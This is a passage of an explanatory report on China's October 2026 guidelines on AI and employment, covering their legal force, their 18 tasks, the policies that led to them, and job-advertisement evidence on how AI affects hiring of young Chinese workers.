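# China's October 2026 guidelines on artificial intelligence and employment

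## What did China's government issue in October 2026, and how binding is it?

On 23 October 2026 China's government published guidelines on how officials should reconcile the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) with employment. The General Office of the State Council, the secretariat of China's cabinet, had signed them on 16 October as No. 29 in its document series for the year. Their title translates roughly as *Opinions on Adapting to the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development*. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, from creating AI jobs to preparing for mass unemployment.

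The Chinese text, reprinted in full in iFeng's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), opens with two aims. Officials are to expand AI's benefits for employment through new jobs, improvements to old ones, and more start-ups. They are also to slow displacement, which means the loss of a job, or of an opening that would have existed, because AI does the work. A company that stops hiring because it uses AI therefore displaces people even if it dismisses no one. The General Office wrote *jianhuan* (减缓), to slow or ease, and nowhere set the goal of preventing displacement altogether. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about 3 million US dollars) had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

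### The issuer, and what "opinions" are

The State Council, headed by the premier, is the executive branch of China's central government, and the ministries and provincial governments answer to it. Its General Office circulates documents on its behalf, and according to the preamble, the Council agreed to this one. The guidelines still rank a little below the two policies they build on, because the State Council issued those in its own name. They are the August 2025 opinions on AI Plus (the national programme to spread AI through the economy) and the employment-first plan for 2026–2030, published in June 2026.

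"Opinions" (*yijian*, 意见) are a standard type of document in Chinese administration, in which a higher authority sets out how it wants lower ones to handle an important matter. Officials treat them as instructions, although the English word suggests optional advice. They are not legislation. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes laws; the State Council makes administrative regulations, which the premier signs; and ministries make rules within their own fields. Laws, regulations and rules can all bind companies, within limits that are tighter at each lower rank.

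In *人工智能就业风险审查* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying classes the guidelines as an administrative "normative document", the broad category for official texts below regulations and rules. China's Administrative Penalty Law lets only laws, regulations and rules create penalties, so the General Office could not have used the guidelines to fine an employer.

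### The 18 tasks

The document has eight parts. The first sets out the general aims, the last describes the arrangements for carrying them out, and the other six cover the areas listed below, numbered as in the original.

| Area | No. | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs with AI | 1 | Open up AI jobs in new industries, with different roles for eastern and inland regions |
| | 2 | Help small firms adopt AI cheaply and keep or add staff |
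| | 3 | Back AI start-ups through state investment funds and open-source communities |
| | 4 | Develop new AI occupations and publish standards for them |
| Employment-friendly upgrading | 5 | Find new work in traditional industry, farming and services |
| | 6 | Slow displacement by steering where and how fast AI spreads |
| | 7 | Set up employment-risk assessment for AI projects |
| Skills | 8 | Train AI specialists in universities and vocational schools |
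| | 9 | Run AI training for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed, among others |
| Employment services | 10 | Use AI to match people with the policies meant for them |
| | 11 | Upgrade job-search platforms and labour-dispute services with AI |
| | 12 | Support displaced workers who need to change jobs |
| Rights and social security | 13 | Protect workers' rights where people work alongside machines |
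| | 14 | Improve social insurance for flexible and platform workers |
| | 15 | Adapt pay and income distribution to AI |
| Monitoring and response | 16 | Monitor job risks from AI and give early warning |
| | 17 | Survey and research AI's effects on jobs |
| | 18 | Prepare official responses to AI-related unemployment |

Job creation comes first and fills all of tasks 1 to 5. Displacement enters at task 6.

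### Orders to officials, encouragement to companies

The guidelines are addressed to the governments of the provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run cities, and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council, but not to companies. Most sentences in the Chinese text have no grammatical subject, as is normal in official Chinese, so readers and translators have to work out who must do what from the verb and the list of addressees.

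Task 7, on employment-risk assessment, contains some of the firmest wording. Such an assessment is an official estimate, made while a project is under review, of the jobs it may remove, change or create. Reviewers are to carry one out alongside the review when an AI project in a "market-access field" may cause a fairly large shock to employment. (The General Office did not define market-access fields; the term appears to mean activities that companies need state permission to enter.) The sentence containing this instruction does not use "encourage" or "explore", and it adds that the departments concerned "are to" (*yao*, 要) arrange support for workers who must change jobs. The instruction is looser for projects in all other fields, where officials assess "in light of actual conditions". This leaves them a good deal of room to decide when an assessment is worth making.

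The last area is just as clear, and its tasks are orders from a cabinet office to the officials who work under it. Task 16 requires government departments to share data on AI and employment, and task 17 requires them to run a special survey of AI's effects on jobs. Task 18 adds AI to the risks that the state's existing system for dealing with mass unemployment must cover, and calls for contingency plans.

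Task 6 is more mixed. It says AI should go first to jobs with labour shortages or dangerous conditions. In labour-intensive industries, the scope, intensity and pace of adoption should be handled in a "steady and prudent" way, with as little shock to workers as possible. Only one sentence of the task mentions companies. It "encourages" them to "explore" an unemployment buffer period, without fixing its length or pay, and to give affected workers advance notice and help in changing jobs. Employers that do none of this do not violate the guidelines.

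No sentence in the 18 tasks puts a new duty directly on a company. Officials are to "guide" companies towards suitable pay systems for AI staff and "encourage" them to spend more on public-interest AI. Task 13 comes closest to compulsion. Officials are to press employers to respect workers' rights to pay, rest and safe conditions, but "in accordance with law", and the law already contains those rights. Under task 12, displaced workers who meet the conditions get job-search help, and insured unemployed people get their benefits in full and on time, in both cases "according to regulations". This is a promise to apply existing entitlements properly, without adding new ones.

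The General Office also uses the word "encourage" when it asks universities to change their course offerings and local governments to add AI specialisms to their systems of professional titles. Some of what looks like a state programme is therefore as optional as the buffer period.

English summaries often lose these differences. In Caixin's *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, Zhang and Fan (2026) kept the main one, writing of "directing officials" to assess job risks and "urging companies" to give notice. The AI-generated digest attached to their article used "requiring" for both. Their own opening sentence applies the assessment to "high-impact AI projects" in general, although the firm version of the instruction is restricted to market-access fields.

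EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) contains a different kind of error. The "Tells Firms" in its headline is too strong, since employers are only "encouraged" to act, as Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) correctly puts it. The EconoTimes article also says companies were "asked to set limits" on AI in labour-intensive industries, but the Chinese sentence does not mention companies. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, interprets the same sentence as a call on local governments, which fits the guidelines' list of addressees far better, though that list also includes ministries.

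Farquharson also described the sentence on labour-intensive industries as an unequivocal call to slow adoption, and said this was new from such an authoritative body. "Unequivocal" seems too strong for an instruction to be prudent that specifies no pace and ends with "as far as possible". Farquharson's wider judgement, that the government remains strongly in favour of spreading AI, fits the order of the tasks in the guidelines and the weight given to each.

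### Missing numbers, money and definitions

The guidelines contain no numerical target or deadline, although opinions, the type of document they are, can include both. The State Council's AI Plus document, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), set a goal for the use of new smart devices and AI agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Officials therefore have dated numerical targets for spreading AI but none for limiting the displacement that may follow. Training is a partial exception, since Huxiu reports that the employment-first plan contains a goal of 10 million subsidised training places a year, though that goal predates the guidelines and is not specific to AI.

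The guidelines include no budget. The General Office pointed instead to existing funding for companies, through a special loan scheme for those that keep or add staff, a national venture-capital fund and a national fund for the AI industry. For displaced workers, the guidelines offer public employment services and unemployment insurance. According to Caixin's digest, the funding of buffer periods, retraining and income support remains unspecified.

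The guidelines do not define several terms that their measures depend on. Task 7 does not specify how many jobs make a "fairly large" shock, how to count them, or which projects fall within market-access fields. Task 6 does not list the labour-intensive industries or set a threshold for "large-scale" use of AI. If a project gets a bad assessment, the guidelines provide for help to the workers but do not mention delaying, changing or refusing the project. They set no penalties for officials or companies.

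### How a document without penalties can still have effect

Zhang Ying thinks that in practice the guidelines can serve as internal guidance for government bodies, signal where policy resources should go, and give courts a reference when they weigh the values at stake in a case.

The internal guidance is the most certain of these. The closing part instructs every region and department to carry out the guidelines, gives the coordinating role to the human resources and the development and reform authorities at each level, and calls for reports on major matters to the Communist Party leadership and the State Council. An official who ignores these instructions breaks no law but must still answer to superiors. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) notes that local governments are to act according to local conditions,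 so the effort they make may vary depending on whether a province is more concerned about investment or jobs.

The guidelines can redirect money without a new budget. Task 7 includes steering "innovation resources" towards uses of AI with large potential to create jobs, and task 1 opens the special loan scheme to qualifying AI companies. A company that wants a state-backed loan or investment therefore has a reason to show that its product creates jobs, although no rule requires it to.

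Local governments and ministries can also write the details that the General Office left out, some of them in binding form. Later documents can make a general call more specific. The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 called for stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, and fourteen months later task 7 of the guidelines attached such assessment to project review. Delivery platforms may offer another precedent. According to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*, the authorities first told platforms to loosen the delivery times that had pushed drivers to break traffic rules. They then separately required companies to file detailed disclosures about their algorithms, as part of a broader regulation on recommendation algorithms. If the guidelines follow a similar path, the obligations on employers will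 come in a later, higher-ranking text.

The guidelines' influence on courts is harder to judge because, months before they appeared, a Chinese court had already stated that companies cannot unilaterally lay off workers or cut their pay because of technological progress (Fortune, 2026). Such rulings rest on labour contract law, which binds employers with or without the guidelines. The guidelines may make judges more comfortable ruling this way, but they do not give dismissed workers any new grounds to sue.

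Zhang Ying expects the soft wording of Task 7 to become firmer, and makes two separate forecasts about assessment. The first, which has no date, is that assessment may become a real checkpoint. It is not a separate permit today, but it is part of project review, and detailed rules could make it enforceable. The second is that within one to two years, guidance from the human resources ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), together with local rules, will make assessment a routine compliance step for companies.

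If the assessment is a compliance step, a company can complete it by filing a form, and officials need little more than a template. If it is a checkpoint, an official can stop the project, which requires a threshold, a method and a legal power to refuse. The October text compels neither outcome and sets no date by which the two agencies must publish anything. Zhang's dated forecast is still plausible for market-access fields, where companies already need the state's permission. A company waiting for approval cannot easily refuse to answer a question about jobs, whatever the rank of the document behind it. Elsewhere, officials may choose whether to assess a project, and most companies deploying AI have no approval at stake.

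## What led to the guidelines, and who must carry them out?

Much of the October 2026 text had appeared in earlier documents, as drafters carried many phrases over from one to the next. Over the previous two years, AI had grown from a brief reference in China's employment policy into a subject with 18 tasks of its own.

### From a brief reference to a separate document

In September 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on high-quality and full employment. Such joint documents carry more weight than anything the State Council issues alone. The guidelines called on officials to "proactively respond" to the effect of AI and other fast-developing technologies on jobs (Zhou 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*), but this instruction was too general to act on.

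A less noticed provision of the 2024 document has had more influence. It required officials to assess job creation and unemployment risk whenever they made a major policy, settled on a major project or decided where to place major industrial capacity, as the Beijing News (新京报) reported in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026). Task 7 of the October 2026 guidelines applies the same idea to AI projects.

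The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 cover six fields, from science and industry to public welfare and international cooperation, and discuss employment mainly in one paragraph. There, the State Council asked officials to promote AI in jobs with labour shortages or dangerous conditions, and to guide "innovation resources" towards areas with high potential for creating jobs (State Council, 2025, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The General Office later used nearly the same phrases in tasks 6 and 7.

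The paragraph also contains a clause on risk assessment, which translators have read in two ways. In the Georgetown version, officials are to strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which would mean using AI to do the assessing. Geopolitechs reads it as assessing the employment risks that arise from AI applications. Geopolitechs is almost certainly right, because task 7 of the guidelines has a very similar heading (人工智能应用就业风险评估) and opens with a sentence about judging AI's effect on employment.

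In October 2025 the Central Committee, at its fourth plenary session, called for better assessment and early warning of impacts on employment, and for a response to the effects of new technologies on jobs. Hunan province published its plan for carrying out AI Plus the same month. According to Geopolitechs, the plan stayed close to the national wording, calling for employment risks to be assessed and innovation to be steered towards job creation, and stating the goal of "reducing the impact on employment".

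On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (the human resources ministry), which runs employment policy, training and social insurance, announced that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs. *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026) reported that a new five-year employment plan was also on the way. The October guidelines are very probably the document the ministry announced, although the General Office issued them. This gives them a wider reach, because a ministry in China has the same rank as a province and cannot give orders to provincial governments or other ministries. The General Office can, with the State Council's approval.

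Two broader employment documents came out first. One was an action plan that the State Council's leading group on employment promotion and labour protection approved on 30 April and the government released on 18 May. Much of it concerned jobs for graduates. It required state-owned enterprises to raise the proportion of campus recruitment by more than five percentage points, according to *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring* (Li, 2026). On AI, the plan promised guidelines on upgrading traditional industries, encouraged companies to retrain affected workers, and aimed to raise demand for data labellers and AI trainers.

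### The employment-first plan of June 2026

The State Council published its employment-first plan for 2026–2030 on 17 June. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, counted 32 measures in it. Item 3 of the Chinese text builds on the 2024 assessment requirement. Officials are to treat the number of jobs a project supports as an important reference in investment decisions, and to be cautious about policies that clearly shrink employment. After a policy or project starts, they are to keep monitoring its effect on jobs and adjust it if necessary.

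Item 4 treats AI only as an opportunity. Officials are to push AI Plus further, turn uses of AI into start-ups, and explore forms of work that combine people and machines. The risks come near the end of the plan, where item 32 calls for an early warning and response system for AI's effects on employment. The previous five-year employment plan had mentioned AI mainly as a risk, according to the AI-generated digest of a report by Caixin Global.

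The plan also has a box setting out an "action" on adapting to AI to promote employment. People's Daily, the party's newspaper, named three programmes in it:

- a programme for creating jobs with AI;
- a programme for finding untapped AI jobs in traditional sectors;
- a programme of support for workers who must change jobs.

Tasks 1, 5 and 12 of the guidelines address the same topics, partly in the same words. *未来5年就业优先怎么干？* (Zhang Huaishui, 2026) quoted another passage of the plan, on cheap and simple AI upgrades for small firms, which reappears in task 2.

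Science and Technology Daily reported on 9 July that the human resources ministry had adopted all three programmes in its own five-year plan. On 10 October officials told a government press conference that the AI action would go ahead, according to Xinhua. The General Office signed the guidelines on 16 October.

### How ambitious are the adoption targets?

As these employment documents came out, the government was also committed to spreading AI quickly. The AI Plus targets are for the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Georgetown translation has "penetration rate" for the first figure and "adoption rate" for the second, but the Chinese original uses one term, *pujilü* (普及率), for both, so they are stages of a single target. The government aims for AI to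 be used throughout the economy and society by 2035.

The State Council did not specify whether the percentages in the target refer to people, companies or devices in use, and the difference matters greatly for employment. The opinions' examples of smart devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables. If devices count, China could get some way towards 70 percent by replacing old phones, and few people would lose their jobs as a result.

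AI agents are a more direct threat to jobs, because they can do work that companies now pay staff to do. The opinions call for widespread use of agents and smart devices in sectors including software, finance, law, logistics and trade. In a November 2025 article that Geopolitechs translated, Gong Piming, a researcher at an institute under the National Development and Reform Commission, listed software engineers, clerical assistants and junior accountants among the first workers affected.

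The government therefore wants offices to use AI agents and office workers to stay employed. In its documents, it mostly treats the spread of AI as settled and tries to manage the consequences. In item 3 of the June plan, for example, the State Council required caution towards policies that shrink employment. AI Plus would seem an obvious case, yet in item 4 the State Council told officials to push it further and presented it as a source of jobs.

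Ouyang Jun, a professor quoted in the Caixin digest, called the plan's system for assessing employment impacts a "very significant signal" but warned that it could conflict with other policy goals. The Next Web, in *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*, described monitoring AI's effects as a "political hedge" behind the country's AI expansion. That reading seems fair, since the June plan makes avoiding large-scale unemployment its bottom line and the October guidelines add AI to the risks that officials must prepare for.

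### Who coordinates the work

The human resources authorities and the development and reform authorities share the coordinating role but have different powers. Human resources offices handle unemployment benefits, training and job placement, but they do not usually decide which investments go ahead. Development and reform commissions plan investment and approve or register many projects, so they are better placed to make employment part of a project's review. However, the human resources offices have more of the knowledge needed to judge how a project would affect employment.

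The General Office did not assign any of the 18 tasks to a named ministry. Chinese policy documents often list the responsible bodies in brackets after each task, but this one refers at most to "departments concerned". Sometimes the responsible body is fairly clear from the subject. University courses, for example, are a matter for the education authorities. It is less clear who should run the special survey of AI's effects on jobs in task 17, because the human resources ministry and the statistics bureau could each argue that it is their own responsibility or the other's.

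Supervision is clearer under the employment-first plan. The State Council made the National Development and Reform Commission and the human resources ministry responsible for monitoring and evaluating the plan's progress and for improving measures where needed. The plan includes the three AI programmes, so the corresponding parts of the guidelines should come under the same evaluation. The guidelines do not set up their own evaluation for the remaining tasks.

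How well the agencies will cooperate is uncertain. Tang Daisheng of Beijing Jiaotong University, quoted in *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026), said that employment policies no longer operate in isolation and are now built into industrial development and innovation. Seven months earlier, Gong had written that departments did not fully coordinate on the risks AI poses to jobs. Tang was describing the design of the new plan, which could correct the earlier practice Gong described, but a shared duty to coordinate is weak evidence that the practice has changed.

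Provinces adapt the guidelines to local conditions and can go further than the national text. Jiangsu, for example, had already raised the idea of a minimum level of human participation in labour-intensive industries in its September 2026 measures, according to the Beijing News.

### Why local officials may favour adoption

Chongqing, a centrally run city of about 32 million people, has set faster targets than the national ones. Its AI Plus action plan of December 2025 aims for adoption above 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and above 80 percent by 2027. On 31 July 2026, six weeks after the State Council published the employment-first plan, the city issued a five-year plan for AI. That plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), sets 2030 targets of more than 250 billion yuan (about 35 billion US dollars) for the city's core AI industry and above 90 percent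 for adoption.

Other local governments have similar reasons to favour adoption, although one city does not establish a national pattern. Superiors judge Chinese officials partly by whether they meet their targets, and a percentage target with a deadline is easy to check. The benefits also tend to be local, while some of the harm falls elsewhere. An AI company brings investment and tax revenue to its home city, but its customers may cut jobs in other provinces. A migrant worker who loses a factory job may go home, leaving a different local government to deal with the unemployment.

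Displacement can also be hard to see, because officials have no dismissal to record when a company leaves a vacancy unfilled. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told the Beijing News that AI at this stage mostly replaces particular tasks, and that companies may respond by freezing recruitment or creating fewer new posts.

Local officials also have reasons to worry about unemployment. According to the Caixin digest, the employment-first plan keeps a national ceiling of 5.5 percent on the annual average of the surveyed urban unemployment rate, China's official rate from household surveys. A sudden wave of layoffs would draw the attention of their superiors, and an official who had ignored the guidelines would find the layoffs hard to explain.

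But the ceiling covers unemployment from all causes. An office worker who loses a job to AI and becomes a delivery driver counts as employed, even if the new work is less secure and pays less. A local government could meet its adoption target and help keep unemployment under the ceiling while many people moved into worse jobs. The incentive to slow adoption is stronger when AI causes many dismissals in one place at once than when companies gradually reduce hiring.

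### What has followed since 23 October

The Beijing News reviewed local measures on 28 October, five days after the guidelines came out. Every measure it gave a date for came before the guidelines, including Jiangsu's September measures and an injury-insurance pilot for platform workers that Jilin province began in July. The article mentioned no ministry or provincial document issued to carry out the guidelines.

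It would have been early for a provincial plan to carry out the new guidelines. The State Council released the AI Plus opinions on 26 August 2025, and Hunan's plan for carrying them out followed in October and Chongqing's on 13 December. If provinces moved at the same pace this time, their plans would appear between about late November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

A related national document was already in preparation before the guidelines came out. At the press conference on 10 October, vice-minister Li Zhong said the human resources ministry would work with other departments on a document about creating jobs by expanding service industries, according to iFeng. Li called services the main channel for absorbing workers. The document could add detail to task 5, which calls for more service jobs. Rules for assessing AI projects would have to be drawn up separately, with the cooperation of the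 authorities that review those projects.

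## How far is AI affecting jobs in China, especially for young people?

China's overall unemployment rate has barely moved as AI has spread. The surveyed urban rate was 5.1 percent in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). It averaged 5.2 percent over the first ten months, the same as a year earlier. Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October, it was 17.2 percent for ages 16–24 and 7.3 percent for ages 25–29, compared with 3.9 percent for ages 30–59, according to National Bureau of Statistics figures in 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). These age-group rates exclude students.

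New graduates join the search for work each summer. A record 12.22 million students graduated from China's universities and colleges in 2025, according to Li (2026) in *New policies seek to boost employment*, and the Ministry of Education forecast about 12.7 million for 2026.

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese employers are advertising fewer of the office jobs that AI can partly do, and that this is hurting beginners most. Nobody has shown how much of youth unemployment this decline accounts for, and the rate was already very high before AI tools were widely used in China.

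### What the youth unemployment rate measures

The survey counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past three months, and could start a suitable one within two weeks (Shao Xingyu and Dong Dezhi, 2024, *如何理解青年失业率统计口径调整？*, written for the broker Guosen Securities). The bureau divides the number of unemployed people by the labour force, which is everyone who is either employed or unemployed. Both numbers exclude people who neither work nor look for work.

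The unemployment rate can therefore fall when people give up looking for work. Suppose a town has 100 young people who have left education, of whom 60 work, 12 are looking for work and 28 do neither. The rate is 12 out of 72, or 16.7 percent. If four of the 12 stop looking, the rate drops to 8 out of 68, or 11.8 percent, although nobody has found a job.

The unemployment rate also doesn't measure job quality, since it counts delivery drivers and other gig workers as employed. The Star's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* (2026) put gig work at nearly half of urban jobs and called it a significant buffer against unemployment. The survey covers only urban areas, so it doesn't count graduates who give up and go home to a village.

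Until 2023 the youth unemployment rate included students. The bureau stopped publishing it after it reached a record 21.3 percent in June of that year, and resumed in January 2024 with a rate that excluded students, which was 14.9 percent for December (Newsday, 2024). The 2023 record is therefore not comparable with today's figures. Officials said the new rate better reflects young people who have actually entered the workforce, but the timing raised suspicion. Soo (2024), in *China starts publishing youth jobless data again*, wrote of an "apparent improvement", and Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) noted that the bureau would need to recalculate earlier months before anyone could judge the trend.

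The change was defensible, since a student who cannot find an evening job has a smaller problem than a graduate with no income. But it also made the rate more seasonal. Final-year students may have been looking for work since the previous autumn, but they enter the age-group figures only after leaving university, and millions leave at once. The table shows the effect in 2026, using figures from the bureau's monthly releases as carried by 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年5月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), 第一财经's *国家统计局发布2026年7月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), 中新网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), and, for August, Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026).

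| 2026 | Ages 16–24 (%) | Ages 25–29 (%) | Ages 30–59 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 15.6 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| July | 17.9 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| August | 18.9 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| September | 18.0 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| October | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

August's rate of 18.9 percent equalled the highest since the bureau adopted the new method. Xiao Ning, who heads the bureau's population and employment statistics department, attributed the rise in July and August to graduation and said it was smaller than in 2025. A swing of more than three points in three months is large enough to hide any gradual effect of AI, so only comparisons between the same month in different years are very useful.

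The rate for ages 25–29 is less affected by this problem. The bureau began publishing it separately in 2024, reasoning that most people now graduate at around 24 and settle into work by 29. The Star reported a sharp rise in this group's rate in April 2026, when it was unclear whether a lasting increase had begun. The later figures show no lasting increase, as the rate stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 percent in the months shown above.

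### Dismissals, hiring freezes and changed tasks

A company that starts using AI can dismiss people, stop replacing those who leave, or keep its staff and change what they do. Dismissals are probably not the most common result.

The Beijing News described the case of a graduate in Japanese from Guangdong, surnamed Guo, who checked AI translations of subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. Her employer later gave the checking to AI as well and laid her off. By contrast, Yuchen, a customer service worker at the online retailer JD.com, now works on improving the company's chatbot. With nearly ten years' experience of answering customers, he could tell where it went wrong. JD.com says it has helped several thousand people move into upgraded roles over two years.

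The labour researcher Bao Chunlei thinks that AI so far mainly replaces tasks, and points out that most jobs still contain complicated parts that need a person. Likewise, a factory robot that takes over one step on an assembly line may be filling a vacancy or helping the factory produce more, so the number of automated steps does not show how many workers have been displaced.

When AI takes over part of a job, the effect on workers depends on which tasks it takes. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a 2026 research review by the Peking University economists Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, describes a model of this by the American economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If AI takes the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise but fewer people qualify. If AI takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay may fall. A case in Global Neighbours' *How AI is rewiring white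 collar work in China* fits the second pattern. Xia Xue had moved into AI video editing at a company that switched from filmed to AI-generated dramas. The company laid her off anyway, because the work had become easy enough for less experienced people to do for lower pay.

Beginners suffer more often from the first pattern and from hiring freezes. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, told Caixin that companies would rather cut outside recruitment than fire current staff, and that this is why the overall unemployment rate has stayed stable. In Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), she said that even when small layoffs occur, many of the workers quickly find other jobs.

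Even a partial hiring freeze can sharply reduce openings for graduates. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each year it hires 20 new graduates to replace the 20 people who retire or resign. If AI lets it do the same work with 190 people, it can hire 10 graduates instead of 20 and dismiss nobody. Its workforce shrinks by 5 percent, but its openings for graduates fall by half. The 10 graduates who miss out were never employees, so they don't appear in layoff records. If they keep looking for work, they add to the youth unemployment rate, while the rate for ages 30–59 does not change.

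The next year 19 of the 190 employees leave. If AI has taken over no further work, the company hires 19 people, almost as many as before. A single cut in staffing needs therefore affects one year's graduates far more than those who follow. Graduate hiring would stay at half its old level only if the company kept shrinking by about 5 percent a year.

US payroll records show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. Reduced hiring explained most of this gap, and experienced workers had no comparable one. The main Chinese studies use job advertisements, which cannot show who left a company or why.

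### What Chinese job advertisements show

Most of these studies first give each occupation an "exposure" score, which estimates how much of its work a language model could do. In 2024, for example, Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin gave editing and translation 0.89, and administrative, financial and legal work 0.68. Job advertisements fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher scores, according to Li Shangyi (2025). A high score does not mean that employers have started using AI for that work.

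The largest study is ShanghaiTech University's *AI时代的中国劳动力市场* (2026). Its researchers collected 743 million records of online job advertisements from 2022 to April 2026. Removing duplicates left 116 million job descriptions in 1,267 occupations. The researchers broke a sample of the descriptions into individual duties and requirements, had a language model score each for exposure to AI, and applied the scores to the whole collection. They compared demand in exposed occupations with demand in the least exposed ones, mostly jobs that people must do on site, using September to December 2023 as the baseline.

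By this measure, demand in exposed occupations was 2.6 percent below the comparison group in 2024, 30.1 percent below in 2025 and 16.9 percent below in early 2026. The ShanghaiTech researchers think companies experimented in 2024, cut too far in 2025 and then rehired for some broader roles. The gap narrowed in early 2026, but the earlier losses remained, as in the example of the 200-person company. The cumulative shortfall grew from 1.0 percent to 10.1 percent and then 15.1 percent, and came to about 13.6 million advertisements.

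The decline was steepest for people near the start of their careers. It was much steeper in jobs asking for one to three years' experience than in those asking for five to ten, where exposure to AI made almost no difference. Among pay bands, jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month (roughly 700 to 1,100 US dollars) were the worst affected. Above 12,000 yuan, jobs more exposed to AI did slightly better than less exposed ones. A higher degree reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

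The researchers state that their evidence is descriptive and does not establish cause. The main difficulty is the comparison group. If in-person work grew for unrelated reasons, such as the expansion of food delivery, the gap would widen even if AI had no effect. In some industries, the 2025 cuts also exceeded the share of work that the researchers estimate a language model could take over. They interpret this as panic by employers, but a fall in business would also produce such cuts. The 13.6 million advertisements also do not correspond to 13.6 million jobs, since one advertisement can cover several posts or none that the company ever fills.

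He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, used far less data but a method better suited to finding causes. They took 7,339 advertisements placed on Zhaopin in 2022 and 2023 and treated the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in demand after that date in more exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones. In simplified form, they estimated

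log of people sought = β × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + controls,

where β captures the extra change that comes with greater exposure. The controls allow for permanent differences between occupations and for anything that affected all of them in the same month.

The estimate of β was −0.13, meaning that for every extra point on the exposure index, the number of people sought per advertisement fell by about 13 percent relative to other occupations. Routine office jobs score about 1.5 points higher on average than routine manual jobs. He and Li describe the result as a 13 percent fall in demand, which is a little misleading, because the method measures a difference between occupations, and total hiring could have risen or fallen. The relative fall was 20 percent for routine occupations and just under 7 percent for non-routine ones.

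Their results on experience matter most for young people, because the whole effect on routine work in this sample falls on openings for beginners. Demand for routine jobs that asked for less than a year's experience, or none, fell by about 25 percent per point of exposure. For routine jobs that asked for more, adding the relevant coefficients gives a change of roughly zero.

But He and Li left out campus recruitment and internships, through which many graduates find their first job. Only about a fifth of the advertisements they studied date from before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. December 2022 was also when the Chinese government abandoned most of its zero-Covid restrictions. Restaurants, shops and transport companies could hire freely again, and much of their work has a low exposure score. A recovery concentrated in face-to-face jobs would make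 exposed office jobs look worse by comparison, and the monthly controls would not remove this effect.

The studies also disagree about when AI began to reduce demand. He and Li find an effect already in 2023, but the ShanghaiTech researchers treat the end of that year as free of AI's influence. If He and Li are right, the ShanghaiTech researchers' later figures understate the total effect. If not, He and Li measured the effect of something other than AI.

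Advertisements also give evidence of how tasks have changed, and may be most useful for this because employers describe the work in them. The ShanghaiTech researchers found that many duties AI can perform had spread into other jobs. For instance, companies advertise for fewer specialist copywriters but ask product, maintenance and sales staff to draft documents and analyse data. That is bad for beginners, who used to learn a trade by doing its simple parts. Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, also used difference-in-differences to compare listed companies' advertisements in the year before and the year after Chinese language models came out. They found that the models had raised the pay offered and the degrees and years of experience required. Listed companies are larger than most, so small firms may have reacted differently.

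Consultancy figures deserve less weight, but PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026) is a useful check on the ShanghaiTech findings. It reports that job advertisements in the most exposed quarter of Chinese occupations stood at 53 percent of their 2018 level in 2025, compared with 116 percent in the least exposed quarter. But between 2024 and 2025, advertisements in the most exposed group rose from about 4.4 million to 4.6 million, while those in the least exposed group fell. This was the year in which the ShanghaiTech researchers found their widest gap. The two studies used different advertisements and exposure scores, and PwC warns that its data cover finance, professional services and technology better than informal work. Still, the 30 percent effect should be treated with caution, because another large collection of advertisements does not show it.

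### Other reasons why young people cannot find work

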